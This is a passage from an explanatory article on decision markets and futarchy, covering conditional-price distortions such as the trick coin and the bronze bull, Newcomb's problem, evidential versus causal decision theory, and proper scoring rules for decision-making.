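Choosing B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the drop can be larger. At c = 0.5, a trick coin with a 43% chance of being all heads would trade at the same price as the 60% coin.

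### Bolton Bailey's market

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, ran the example as an actual market. He kept the rules above but added that everyone would learn the true nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a piece from the site's newsletter, traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%, far above the 60% coin. Another user added derivative markets on both coins, hoping to close the gap, but the gap remained.

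A price of $0.90 implies c of about 84%. It should have been close to 100%, since no sensible trader would leave an all-tails coin on top after the reveal. Traders may have allowed for a mistake or a late prank. They may also have seen little point in tying up play money to earn the last ten cents. A single market can't separate these explanations.

The result does confirm that traders understand the refund and price it in, as Dynomight predicted. But it doesn't test the harder claim, that traders would bid up B when the only possible news comes from other people's trading, because Bailey scheduled a public reveal. The rule also worked, and only someone who had acted on the early prices would have chosen badly. By the close everybody knew what B was, and Dynomight accepted that the closing prices reflected the effect of each choice. Flipping B if it is all heads and A otherwise gives heads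 with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, which is much better than the 60% from committing to A at the start.

The newsletter objects that the set-up is contrived because it relies on exact odds that everyone knows, a reveal before the market closes, and a market that settles the choice by itself. The complaint about the reveal is the strongest. The other two seem weak, because vaguer odds would leave the same incentive in place and a binding market settles the choice by definition.

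The newsletter also describes a binding market that did better. A user called Tumbles played rock paper scissors against the site, fixing each move before trading opened. For each possible next move, traders bet on whether the site would win the best-of-seven series if it played that move, and the site played the one with the highest price at the end of the round. The site won 4–3. Someone who moves at random also wins half of such series, so the result is almost no evidence that the market chose well, and the newsletter doesn't claim much for it.

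### A reveal that may come too late

Dynomight answered the point about closing prices with a variant in which the distortion lasts until the close. Nobody knows what coin B is, and every day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If he draws a 1, he closes the markets at once and flips the coin with the higher price. If he draws a 2, he reveals what coin B is. If he draws any other number, nothing happens.

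A 1 and a 2 are equally likely, so the reveal comes before the close half the time. If B is all tails, its buyers have a 50% chance of a refund, so c is 0.5 and B's price is $0.742. The price stays there until the draw. If a 1 comes first, the organiser flips B, although every trader knows that A is the better coin.

This is a stronger example than Bailey's. All the traders are honest and have the same information, the decision maker has no discretion, and the rule still picks the worse action.

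### Why no payment formula removes the problem

According to a theorem by Dynomight, if a market cancels bets at low prices, no payout formula leads traders always to bid what they truly expect the outcome to be. A buyer pays x, the contract closes at price y, and the outcome z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She receives f(x, y, z), where f can be any formula that gives her x back whenever y is below some threshold t.

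The proof compares two sets of beliefs. Under both, the trader thinks there is a 50% chance that the contract will close below $0.50, the threshold. Both also agree completely about what happens when it closes above, where the coin has a 60% chance of heads. They differ only about the coin in the cases where the contract closes low. Under one set of beliefs its chance of heads there is 20%, which makes 40% overall, and under the other it is 40%, which makes 50% overall. In general, her expected payout is

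x · P(y < t) + P(y ≥ t) · E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ t]

and every term is the same under both sets of beliefs. She would therefore pay the same price in either case, whatever f is, although her true expectation is 40% in one and 50% in the other. So the price can't reveal which of the two she holds.

Dynomight's original version required the two sets of beliefs to agree only on the average outcome above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, noticed that this wasn't enough, because f might depend on more than the average. Dynomight then required the two sets of beliefs to agree on the whole joint distribution of closing price and outcome, which fixes the proof.

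The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The organiser refunds the buyer in full whenever the contract closes below the threshold.
- The buyer gives this a chance above zero.
- Her own purchase doesn't change her beliefs about the closing price or about the coin.
- Her payout depends on nothing except her price, the closing price and the outcome.

The refund assumption matters less than it appears. An organiser could pay some other amount after a low close, but he couldn't make it depend on how the coin landed, because nobody flips it. Two traders who expect the same closing prices and disagree only about coins that won't be flipped will still bid the same. Flipping the coin occasionally, regardless of price, would help. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, builds on this idea by letting bets stand only in the rare cases when a lottery picks the action.

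Another commenter raised a better objection. Futarchy compares two prices, so the threshold in one market is the price in the other, and a trader's beliefs about what happens if the first action loses show up in the second market. Dynomight answered that the proof still works if the threshold is uncertain and the payout depends on it. That is true of each market separately, but the commenter asked only that the better action end up with the higher price. The theorem doesn't show that this fails, but the two-coin example does, though only if c is above 4%.

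### Hanson's decision trees and the option to wait

Hanson accepts the numbers and agrees that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of such prices. With help from Daniel Martin, he drew decision trees for Bailey's version and the version with the daily draw, and calculated the price of B in each. His tree for Bailey's version includes a small chance α that the market flips the wrong coin after the reveal, whichever kind of coin B is. The break-even price is then 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α). It falls from $1 to $0.59 as α rises from zero to one half, and the observed $0.90 corresponds to an α of about 14%. In the version with the daily draw, he finds that the price of B stays well above $0.59 no matter how often A closes higher.

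In both trees, he says, information arrives between the price and the decision, which he tells organisers to avoid. His remedy for an unknown decision date is a series of markets with "wait" as one of the options, and the version with the daily draw is a good test of it.

Before each day's draw, traders would price three options: A, B and waiting. A contract on B now stands only if the organiser flips B that day, before anyone has learned anything, so it is worth $0.59, while A is worth $0.60. If the organiser waits, half the time the reveal comes first, and the chance of heads is then about 84%. The other half, he draws a 1 and has to choose at once, so he flips A, which has a 60% chance of heads. Waiting is therefore worth about $0.72, so it should have the highest price and be chosen every day until one of the two numbers comes up. In Dynomight's version, the value of learning more could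 only be included in the price of B, whereas here the market on waiting prices it separately.

Each of these markets still takes time to trade, and news that emerges during that time brings back a smaller form of the same problem. Dynomight concedes that a trader who knows she is making the last trade should bid her true beliefs, because she knows what the closing price will be. But if only the last trade reflects true beliefs, everyone has a reason to wait until the last second, which is a poor way to gather information from many people. *Decision Selection Bias* doesn't claim to have settled this in theory, and Hanson says in it that he hopes to run laboratory experiments on how best to turn a history of conditional prices into a decision.

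### Who pushes the price over the line?

Nate Soares, who has written on decision theory, argued in the comments on the 2025 essay that the distortion fades for an action that is about to be chosen. His example is a market on cancer treatments, one of which is to cut off the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that the scans will show this to be the best treatment. While nobody expects the amputation, a trader can buy "cut off the leg" contracts at a high price almost without risk, since she will either get a refund or be right. But if the price rises so high that the surgeons might operate just because traders bought, she should sell.

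The same goes for the bent coin with a threshold of $0.50. Paying $0.45 is safe, because the bet will stand only if other people push the price up, presumably for good reasons. A trader who moves the price from $0.49 to $0.51 can't reason like that, because she is the one who made the bet stand. Soares imagines a trader who accidentally bids the price to $0.51 five minutes before the close but still believes that the coin has a 40% chance of heads. She should sell rather than conclude that somebody must have discovered something. He takes this to show that conditional prices are unreliable for unlikely actions, but that the argument gives no reason to distrust the market's choice of the best action.

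He is right about the last five minutes, and his point shows a weakness in the theorem, which treats the closing price as something the trader only observes. But his general rule, that nobody should bid an action into first place without believing that it deserves to be first, is too strong. In the version with the daily draw, suppose B trades at $0.70 and A at $0.60. A buyer of B gains $0.30 with probability 0.59. She loses $0.70 only if B is all tails and the draw ends the market before the reveal, which has probability 0.205. On average she makes about three cents, so she should buy B even though she knows that it is the worse coin and that her purchase helps keep it in first place.

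Soares's argument and Hanson's both depend on whether further information can arrive between a trade and the decision. If none can, the trader bids what she believes. If some can, the refund is worth something to her, even if the action she is bidding on is already in first place.

One commenter argued that the market would correct itself, because if too few traders investigate B, those who buy it blindly lose money until some of them start doing their own research. But this assumes that research is profitable. A trader who discovers that B is all tails can sell it at $0.74, but if her selling pushes B's price below A's, the organiser refunds every trade and she earns nothing. Like the engineer who knew that the secret product had failed, she has little reason to correct the price fully.

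### The bronze bull and the bailout

In all the coin examples, the news comes from outside the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues more ambitiously that a binding market can create the misleading correlation by itself. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, a monument to prosperity that would slightly reduce national welfare. But if people expect a country to approve the statue only when its economy is strong, then approval is a sign of good times, and contracts that stand only if the market approves the bull should trade at a high price.

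The model has two equally likely states of the economy. Welfare is 0.5 higher in good times than in bad, and the bull lowers it by 0.1 in both.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare without the bull | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Welfare with the bull | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the market approves the bull | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Given approval, the probability of good times rises from 50% to 80%, and given rejection, it falls to 20%. The "approve" price is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the "reject" price is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Because the "approve" price is 0.2 higher, the rule approves the bull, although building it reduces welfare by 0.1. In general, the price difference is the welfare gap between good and bad times, multiplied by the difference in the probability of good times between approval and rejection, plus the true effect of building. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1.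 If good and bad times are equally likely, the rule approves the bull whenever the chance of approval is above 0.6 in good times and correspondingly below 0.4 in bad times.

A trader who ignored the signal and traded at the true effects would lose money. She would value "approve" at 0.65 and "reject" at 0.75, so she would sell "approve" for 0.65 when it pays 0.80 on average and buy "reject" for 0.75 when it pays 0.60 on average.

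The same bias can also make a bailout that would raise welfare by 0.1 look harmful, if approval is a sign that a crisis is coming. If the chance of approval is 0.2 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, the price difference is 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.1 = −0.2, and the market rejects the bailout. According to the essay, the bias is largest when traders know least about the economy, which is when a market would be most useful.

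### What could link approval to good times?

The model assumes the chances of 0.8 and 0.2. They are reasonable for an advisory market, since governments do commission monuments in booms. In a binding market, approval depends only on prices, so the prices would have to favour the bull in good times and not in bad.

If traders know the state of the economy by the close, "approve" is worth 0.9 and "reject" 1.0 in good times, and 0.4 and 0.5 in bad times. If they have learned nothing, the values are 0.65 and 0.75. "Reject" is worth more in each case, so the market always rejects the bull, and approval can't be a sign of anything.

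According to the essay, traders may share a self-fulfilling belief that approval means good times. It calls this a superstition and compares it to a sunspot equilibrium, in which people coordinate on a signal with no meaning of its own. The belief would also help informed traders. Someone with private news about the economy would normally have to trade in both markets and leave half her money tied up in bets that end in refunds. If she knows which decision goes with her news, she can put all her money into one market.

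This mechanism works for good news. A trader who learns that times will be good expects approval and buys "approve" contracts, which makes approval more likely. But a trader with bad news expects rejection, so she trades in the "reject" market, where she sells because welfare will be lower than the price implies. Her selling lowers the "reject" price and makes approval more likely, the opposite of what the superstition predicts. Trading on the belief therefore tends to undermine it in bad times, and the essay doesn't address this.

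A superstition could survive in another way. Suppose everyone is sure that the market will approve the bull. "Approve" trades at 0.65, and "reject" trades at 0.60 because people associate rejection with hard times. Nobody loses money on this mistake, because every "reject" bet ends in a refund. But a trader who sees that rejecting the bull would be worth 0.75 can buy "reject" contracts until their price passes 0.65. The market then rejects the bull and she makes a profit. If she can't push the price that high, she gets her money back. She needs enough money to keep buying from everyone who disagrees, so the superstition is most likely to last in a thin market. This is Soares's argument again, applied to the second-ranked action.

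A more ordinary source of correlation is a policy whose effect depends on the state of the economy. Say the bull adds 0.1 to welfare in good times, because tourists come to see it, and subtracts 0.3 in bad times, so its average effect is still −0.1. If traders expect to learn the state of the economy before the close, they expect approval only in good times. Early in trading, "approve" should be worth about 1.1 and "reject" about 0.5. The bull now behaves like a trick coin. These prices do no harm if the rule waits for the news, but they do if trading stops before the news arrives, or if the rule averages prices over two weeks, as Hanson's original proposal does, and the news comes on the last day.

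## Newcomb's problem and the decision theory behind conditional prices

If traders know everything the decision maker knows, and no news can arrive before the choice, the conditional price of an action normally matches its effect. The two still differ in Newcomb's problem, and philosophers disagree about which one a rational person should act on. In his 2002 slides, Hanson described decision selection bias as related to this problem.

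### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being that is very good at predicting people's choices offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you arrived, the being predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

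| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes you would expect if you learned that you had taken them. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you learned that you had taken only the opaque box, you would be 99% sure that it was full, so you would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both boxes, you would be 99% sure that the opaque box was empty, so you would expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box.

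Causal decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes they cause. The being has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Let K stand for the facts that the agent can't influence, here whether the box is full, and let V(A, K) be the value of action A when K holds. The evidential value of A is the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(A, K), and the causal value is the sum over K of P(K) × V(A, K). The two theories differ only in whether the agent's action counts as evidence about K. Taking one box has a higher evidential value than taking both whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the difference matters even with a weak predictor.

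Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but people split almost evenly over what it is. According to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), which Newcomb's former collaborator Gregory Benford co-wrote, Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

One-boxers point out that they tend to make more money in Newcomb's problem than causal decision theorists do, an argument Oesterheld and Conitzer set out in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and that anyone who faced the same boxes would have done better by taking both. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that success is a good test of a theory but argues that evidential decision theory fails it, because its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't carry over to other problems.

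### A decision market that takes one box

Caspar Oesterheld argued in a 2017 post, *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory*, that an organisation that always follows its decision market would take one box. Suppose such an organisation is offered the two boxes, and the being predicts what it will do. Traders can buy two contracts, each of which pays whatever the organisation receives. The first is void unless the organisation takes one box, and the second is void unless it takes both.

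The one-box contract is worth $990,000, because in 99% of the cases where it is not cancelled, the being foresaw the choice and filled the box. The two-box contract is worth $11,000. The organisation follows the higher price and takes one box, even though taking both would have yielded $1,000 more whether or not the box was full.

The traders don't have to believe in evidential decision theory for this to happen. Suppose a trader would choose both boxes herself and thinks there is an even chance that the opaque box is full. By her own theory, taking both is worth $501,000, so the two-box contract looks cheap at $11,000. But if she buys it for much more than $11,000, she will lose money on average, because her bet stands only when the organisation takes both boxes, and in nearly all of those cases the being has left the opaque box empty. To make money, she has to estimate the payoff in the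 cases where her bet stands.

This reasoning works for a trader too small to affect the decision. A trader rich enough to change it could buy two-box contracts until they cost more than one-box contracts, which would make the organisation take both boxes. Since everyone expects the organisation to take one box, the opaque box is probably full, and each contract would then pay $1,001,000. But if she is going to do this, the being has probably foreseen it and left the box empty, so each contract will pay $1,000. If she reasons causally, the purchase looks profitable only as long as she doesn't expect to make it. Oesterheld's prices are therefore much more likely to hold in a market with many small traders than in a thin one.

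Traders who never think about decision theory would probably also arrive at these prices by trial and error. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) proves a simple, similar result for any agent that learns by repeating what has worked, including some AI systems.

### Missing information is a different problem

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem but not about the chief executive examples, although people often treat the two as the same objection to decision markets. In the chief executive examples, the decision maker knows something that the traders don't, and under both theories she should use everything she knows. If the board knows that the chief executive's secret product has failed, it would dismiss him under either theory, even though the "keep" price is higher.

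*Prediction Markets are Confounded* blurs this distinction by concluding that the prices can't guide rational agents who follow causal decision theory. The prices can't guide voters who follow evidential decision theory either, because a voter who has heard that the rebels overthrew Kim would put the chance of an attack at zero under both candidates, whichever theory she holds.

*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, a 2024 post by a LessWrong user called philh, gives an example in which missing information distorts only the size of an effect. A bill is equally likely to raise the probability that 100,000 Americans buy Crocs from 5% by three or by five percentage points. The president commissions a study and signs only if the effect is five points. The price of "Crocs boom if he signs" should therefore be 10%, but if he signed without the study, the probability of a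 boom would be 9%. The 10% is the relevant figure for a shop deciding how many pairs to stock if the bill passes, while a president who is thinking of skipping the study needs the 9%.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, nobody has seen inside the opaque box, so the organisation knows nothing that the traders don't. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree even without a difference in information.

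Giving the traders more information doesn't settle the dispute and can leave the organisation poorer. Hanson recommends letting insiders trade, so suppose that one of them can see inside the opaque box and her trades reveal what is in it. If the box is full, the contracts for taking one box and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If it is empty, they are worth nothing and $1,000. The organisation takes both boxes either way, the being foresees this, and the average result is $11,000, compared with $990,000 without the insider.

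So an organisation that reasons evidentially would pay to keep the insider out. The philosopher David Lewis similarly complained in 1981 that evidential theory recommends "managing the news" and so commends the ostrich as rational. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about the theory but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because other theories also recommend taking one box. One of these is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to both the evidential and the causal theory.

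### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a better case for Lewis's complaint, because almost nobody thinks the evidential answer is right. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that some people have a lesion that can cause both cancer and a craving to smoke. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of these 200, 160 have the craving and smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers get cancer. Of the other 800, 80 have the craving and smoke, and none get cancer.

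Of the 240 smokers, 80 (33%) get cancer, compared with 20 (under 3%) of the 760 non-smokers. If someone forced everyone to smoke, or forced everyone to stop, 10% would get cancer.

A woman who enjoys smoking and knows these numbers loses nothing by smoking. But if she ranks her options by what she would expect on learning of her choice, she should quit, even though quitting can't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say the mistake is using conditional probabilities to answer a question about what would happen if one acted differently. A conditional market on her health would have the same flaw, because traders who knew only the statistics would put her risk of cancer at 33% if she smokes and under 3% if she doesn't.

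Defenders of evidential theory reply that she has evidence beyond the statistics. The lesion affects her choice by giving her a craving, and she can feel whether she has one. Suppose she does. Of the 240 people with the craving, 160 have the lesion and 80 get cancer, so her risk is 33%. It stays 33% whether or not she smokes, so once she has noticed the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about her risk. Under evidential theory she should then smoke if she enjoys it, as she should under causal theory. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the urge she feels.

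The defence requires that she can observe whatever connects the lesion to her choice. If the lesion also made people slightly worse at resisting temptation, without any noticeable feeling, giving in would still be evidence that she has the lesion, and under evidential theory she should still resist. Not everyone knows their own reasons that well, and a committee probably knows its own even less well.

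### Can the closing price stand in for known reasons?

A binding market seems to solve this, with its closing prices playing the same part as the craving. The rule picks an action from those public prices alone, so anyone who has seen them learns nothing more from the action itself.

There are two difficulties with this. One is that the woman feels the craving before she decides, but traders have to bid before the closing prices exist, which is why they could overprice the trick coin.

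The other difficulty is that the closing prices determine the decision, which leaves no alternative to compare it with. If the prices favour Boston and the rule always follows them, the chance of opening in Arcadia at those prices is zero. The expected revenue given those prices and a shop in Arcadia is therefore undefined, and no bet can test it. The woman with the craving doesn't have this problem, because some people with cravings could resist. An organisation could get a comparison by occasionally choosing at random, so that both actions sometimes happen at the same prices.

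In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on whether the being predicts the closing prices or the final action. Suppose it predicts the prices and fills the box if they favour taking one. Once traders have seen such prices, the chance that the box is full is about 99%, whatever the organisation then does. Taking both boxes would have an expected value of about $991,000, and the tickle defence leads an evidential organisation to take both, which a good predictor would have foreseen. If the being instead predicts the final action, including any last-minute departure from the rule, the action still gives evidence about the box that the prices don't. A public price can therefore take the place of known reasons in the tickle defence when the hidden factor affects the action only through the price. This is true of most ordinary confounding, but not of a being that predicts the action by means other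 than the price.

### Which conditional should policy use?

In his 2025 exchange with Dynomight, Hanson said that trades and the decisions they inform should use the same conditional, but he didn't take a side between the theories. He argues that if traders and decision makers share their information and their decision theory, they will also agree on their estimates. He adds that the market will settle on whichever version of "if" wins the most bets, and that people should use that version when they decide.

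The weakness here is that the rules of the bet determine which version wins. philh replied to Hanson that even a trader who follows causal theory wouldn't bet on causal probabilities, "because that's just not how the market resolves." In Newcomb's problem, the winning prices under ordinary called-off bets are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Suppose instead that bets stand only when a lottery that the being can't foresee picks the action, and that the organisation otherwise takes the action with the higher price. The lottery's result is unrelated to what is in the box, so the two-box contract is always worth $1,000 more. The organisation therefore takes both boxes, the being expects that, and the prices settle at about $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The traders are equally skilled in both markets, so their profits can't show which theory of choice is correct.

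Dynomight treats the flaw as statistical. The 2025 essay lists Oesterheld's post among earlier discussions of the same or a similar point, but it compares conditional prices to medical data and advises treating them like observational statistics. This position is strong for the coin example, because when no further news is coming, a market that ranks the trick coin first is wrong under both causal and evidential decision theory. But Dynomight also holds that prices should match P(Y|do(A)), which in Newcomb's problem amounts to siding with the two-boxers.

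Many people would accept judging policies causally, whatever they think about Newcomb's boxes. A legislature voting on a law wants to know what the law will do, not what passing it would reveal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers some support from ethics. On one common view, you ought to do whatever would have the best consequences given all the facts, known or unknown. If the facts include that you won't take both boxes, it still makes sense to ask what *would* happen if you did, but arguably not what *will* happen given that you do. So this "ought" has to be causal. Schwarz sees this as a reason, though only an intuitive one, to judge choices under uncertainty causally as well.

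MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue for the opposite policy in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. They think an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually hedge by following evidential theory, even if she finds causal theory much more likely. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better by $979,000 if evidential theory is right, and taking both is better by $1,000 if causal theory is right. Someone who gives evidential theory more than about one chance in a thousand should therefore take one box, provided that she can compare a dollar under one theory with a dollar under the other. That comparison is the most doubtful step in the argument. The wager gives no reason to trust a price distorted by missing information, since such a price is a bad guide under evidential theory too.

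Even a causal theorist has a reason to want an organisation that takes one box, if she can set it up before the being makes its prediction, because her choice of rules then causes the being to fill the box. Governments face a milder version of this problem when banks try to predict whether they will be rescued. Banks that expect a rescue take more risks. Once a crisis comes, refusing to help can't undo those risks, so a causal estimate made then may well favour the rescue. Economists usually recommend committing to a rule beforehand. For a decision market, this means asking traders about a no-rescue law years before any bank is in trouble, when the law can still change what the banks do.

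## Why always taking the best-rated action rewards dishonest forecasts

The distortions described so far arise even when every trader bets what she believes. Another problem is that a forecaster whose forecast determines the action can often earn more by reporting something she doesn't believe. This happens even with a single expert, who has nobody to mislead except the decision maker and expects no further news.

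The decision maker uses the expert's forecast to choose an action, and only the part of the forecast about that action is checked. The expert can therefore steer the decision maker towards the action on which she expects to score best.

### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose a decision maker can take action A or action B, and either can succeed or fail. He asks an expert for each action's chance of success and takes the one she rates higher. He then pays her using a quadratic rule that scores only her forecast for that action. If she reported r, she earns 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the action succeeds and 1 − 2r² if it fails. This is the standard quadratic rule with both penalties doubled, and it is strictly proper for ordinary forecasts.

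The expert believes that A would succeed with chance 0.6 and B with chance 0.1. She compares two reports:

| Her report | Action taken | Pay if it succeeds | Pay if it fails | Average, by her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 (dishonest) | B | −0.62 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Lying about A raises her average pay from 0.52 to 0.82, and the decision maker ends up with an action that fails nine times out of ten. He is unlikely to notice the lie, because she told the truth about B and looks like a good forecaster when it fails. He doesn't try A, so he never learns that her forecast of 0.05 for it was dishonest.

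The expert gains by lying because the quadratic rule gives her a higher expected score when she can be more certain of the outcome. If she honestly reports a chance of p, her expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and rises to 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. She therefore expects as high a score from an action that is almost certain to fail as from one that is almost certain to succeed. Halving the penalties doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because she would then average 0.76 by being honest and 0.91 by lying.

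### One expert, and a deduction for failure

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) and found a partial remedy. In Chen and Kash's restatement, from *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), an expert who reported a success probability of r for the action taken earns 2r − r² if it succeeds and −r² if it fails. Since 2r − r² equals 1 − (1 − r)², this is the standard quadratic rule with one point deducted whenever the chosen action fails.

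The deduction doesn't depend on what she reported, so it gives her no reason to misstate her forecast for the chosen action. But it makes her care which action the decision maker takes. An honest expert now expects p², which is 0.36 if he takes A and 0.01 if he takes B. Exaggerating B's chance doesn't help her either. If she claims it is 0.7, he takes B and she expects to lose 0.35.

Under this rule the decision maker takes the action that the expert thinks best, and the expert's forecast for that action is honest. Her forecast for the other action may be worthless, because she earns the same whether she reports 0.1 or 0.5 for B, as long as A stays ahead. Othman and Sandholm call this kind of rule quasi-strictly proper. They also proved that no strictly proper rule exists if the decision maker always picks one definite action based on the forecasts.

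The deduction for failure, or something like it, is essential because a symmetric scoring rule pays as much for a correct forecast of failure as for an equally confident and correct forecast of success. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that no symmetric rule is even quasi-strictly proper when the decision maker always takes the best-rated action. Chen and Kash's results imply that the symmetric quadratic rule would suit a decision maker who wanted the action whose chance of success is furthest from 0.5, which few people want.

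Chen and Kash also extend the remedy to outcomes with different values. If the expert's forecast implies that the chosen action is worth U on average and it turns out to be worth u, she earns 2Uu − U². As long as values are never negative, she does best by getting the most valuable action taken and honestly forecasting its value.

Quasi-strict honesty may be enough for a manager who will open one shop and never think about the other town again. He could even skip the forecasts and pay one adviser for just a recommendation. But quasi-strict honesty is not enough for a manager who wants to know how close the second town came, or who has to fall back on it when the lease in the first town falls through.

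### Why the remedy fails in a market

A market scoring rule pays a trader the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. In an ordinary prediction market, she can't change the old forecast's score, so the subtraction doesn't affect her incentives. In a decision market, her forecast can change which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which part of the old forecast is scored. This gives her an incentive to steer the decision toward the action for which the old forecast was worst.

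Chen and Kash report an example from Othman and Sandholm that uses the rule with the deduction for failure. The last trader believes that action A has a 0.8 chance of success and action B a 0.75 chance. The current forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. If she corrects B's forecast to 0.75, the decision maker takes A, and she earns nothing because she didn't change A's forecast. If she raises B's forecast to 0.81, the decision maker takes B. Her expected gain is the reward for moving B's forecast from 0.3 to 0.75, less a small penalty for overshooting. Chen and Kash put this gain at about 0.15, but the formula gives (0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.75 − 0.81)², or about 0.20.

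This lie lowers the decision maker's chance of success by only five percentage points, but other lies can lower it much more. If A's forecast is already right, the last trader gains by overstating B's chance whenever the error in B's forecast is larger than the gap between the two actions' true chances. Suppose that A's true chance is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, but the forecast for B is 0.1. Pushing B's forecast just above 0.8 earns her about 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07, and the decision maker chooses B, which lowers his chance of success from 80% to 50%.

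She also expects no loss from exaggerating, because she earns zero if someone later moves A back above B and profits on average if B stays ahead. A later trader who shares her beliefs gains nothing by returning B to 0.75, because the decision maker would then take A, whose forecast needs no correction. The wrong forecasts can therefore persist. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule allows manipulations of this kind if the decision maker always takes the best-rated action.

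A trader can also profit by understating the better option's chance of success. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind energy, and the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing for her correction. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the symmetric quadratic rule. She gains by leading the company to the investment she believes is worse, because she earns money for correcting the solar forecast only if the company chooses solar.

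Chen and Kash point out that only traders who expect to influence the decision have a reason to manipulate forecasts in these ways. A trader who is sure that the market will end up right whatever she does has no reason to lie. Traders with slightly different beliefs can also move a wrong forecast. If the forecasts stand at 0.8 and 0.81, a trader who believes 0.79 and 0.74 has a reason to change at least one of them. Neither point helps much near the close, when the last trader knows that no one will trade after her.

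### What every honest payment rule has in common

Chen and Kash went on to describe all the payment rules that make honesty optimal for a single expert, given any decision rule, including one that uses a lottery. Let P be the expert's whole forecast, covering every outcome under every action, and let φₐ be the probability that the decision rule then gives to action a. Let G(P) be the average pay that an honest expert with beliefs P expects. The payment rule is proper if and only if G is convex and she earns the following when the decision maker takes action a and outcome ω follows:

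S(a, ω) = G(P) − G′(P) · P + G′(P)[a, ω] / φₐ

G′(P), the slope of G at P, lists how fast G rises with each probability in the forecast. The entries for any action with φₐ = 0 must be zero. The rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning convex with no straight segments.

This formula works because the φₐ in the denominator cancels the probability that the decision maker takes action a. An expert who believes Q but reports P then expects a score of G(P) + G′(P) · (Q − P). As Q varies, this expression forms a plane that touches G at P. Because G is convex, it never falls below that plane, so she can't expect more from reporting P than G(Q), the score she expects from reporting Q.

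The two rules above for taking the best-rated action illustrate the convexity condition. Suppose B's chance stays at 0.1 while A's true chance rises from zero. Under the symmetric quadratic rule, an honest expert's expected pay is 0.82 until A overtakes B, then falls to 0.50 as A's chance rises to 0.5. A curve that is flat and then falls is not convex, so the rule can't be proper. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, her expected pay is 0.01 until A's chance reaches 0.1, then rises as the square of A's chance. This curve is convex, but not strictly convex because of the flat stretch, so she can misreport A's chance while A is behind without lowering her expected pay.

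Flat stretches of this kind are unavoidable if some action has no chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) prove this for markets in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Suppose that, after some final forecast, the decision rule gives action k a probability of zero. Take two experts who disagree about k but agree about every other action. No payment depends on how k turns out, so both expect the same payment from any given report, and the best report for one is also best for the other. But their honest reports about k differ, so honesty can't be the uniquely best report for both. Dynomight's theorem about refunds relies on a similar pair of beliefs that payments can't distinguish.

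In a market, a strictly proper payment rule exists if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has a chance above zero of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. This result goes further than Othman and Sandholm's, which covered only decision rules without a lottery. For example, it shows that no such payment rule exists when a committee shortlists the two best-rated projects out of five and tosses a coin between them, because the other three have no chance of being chosen.

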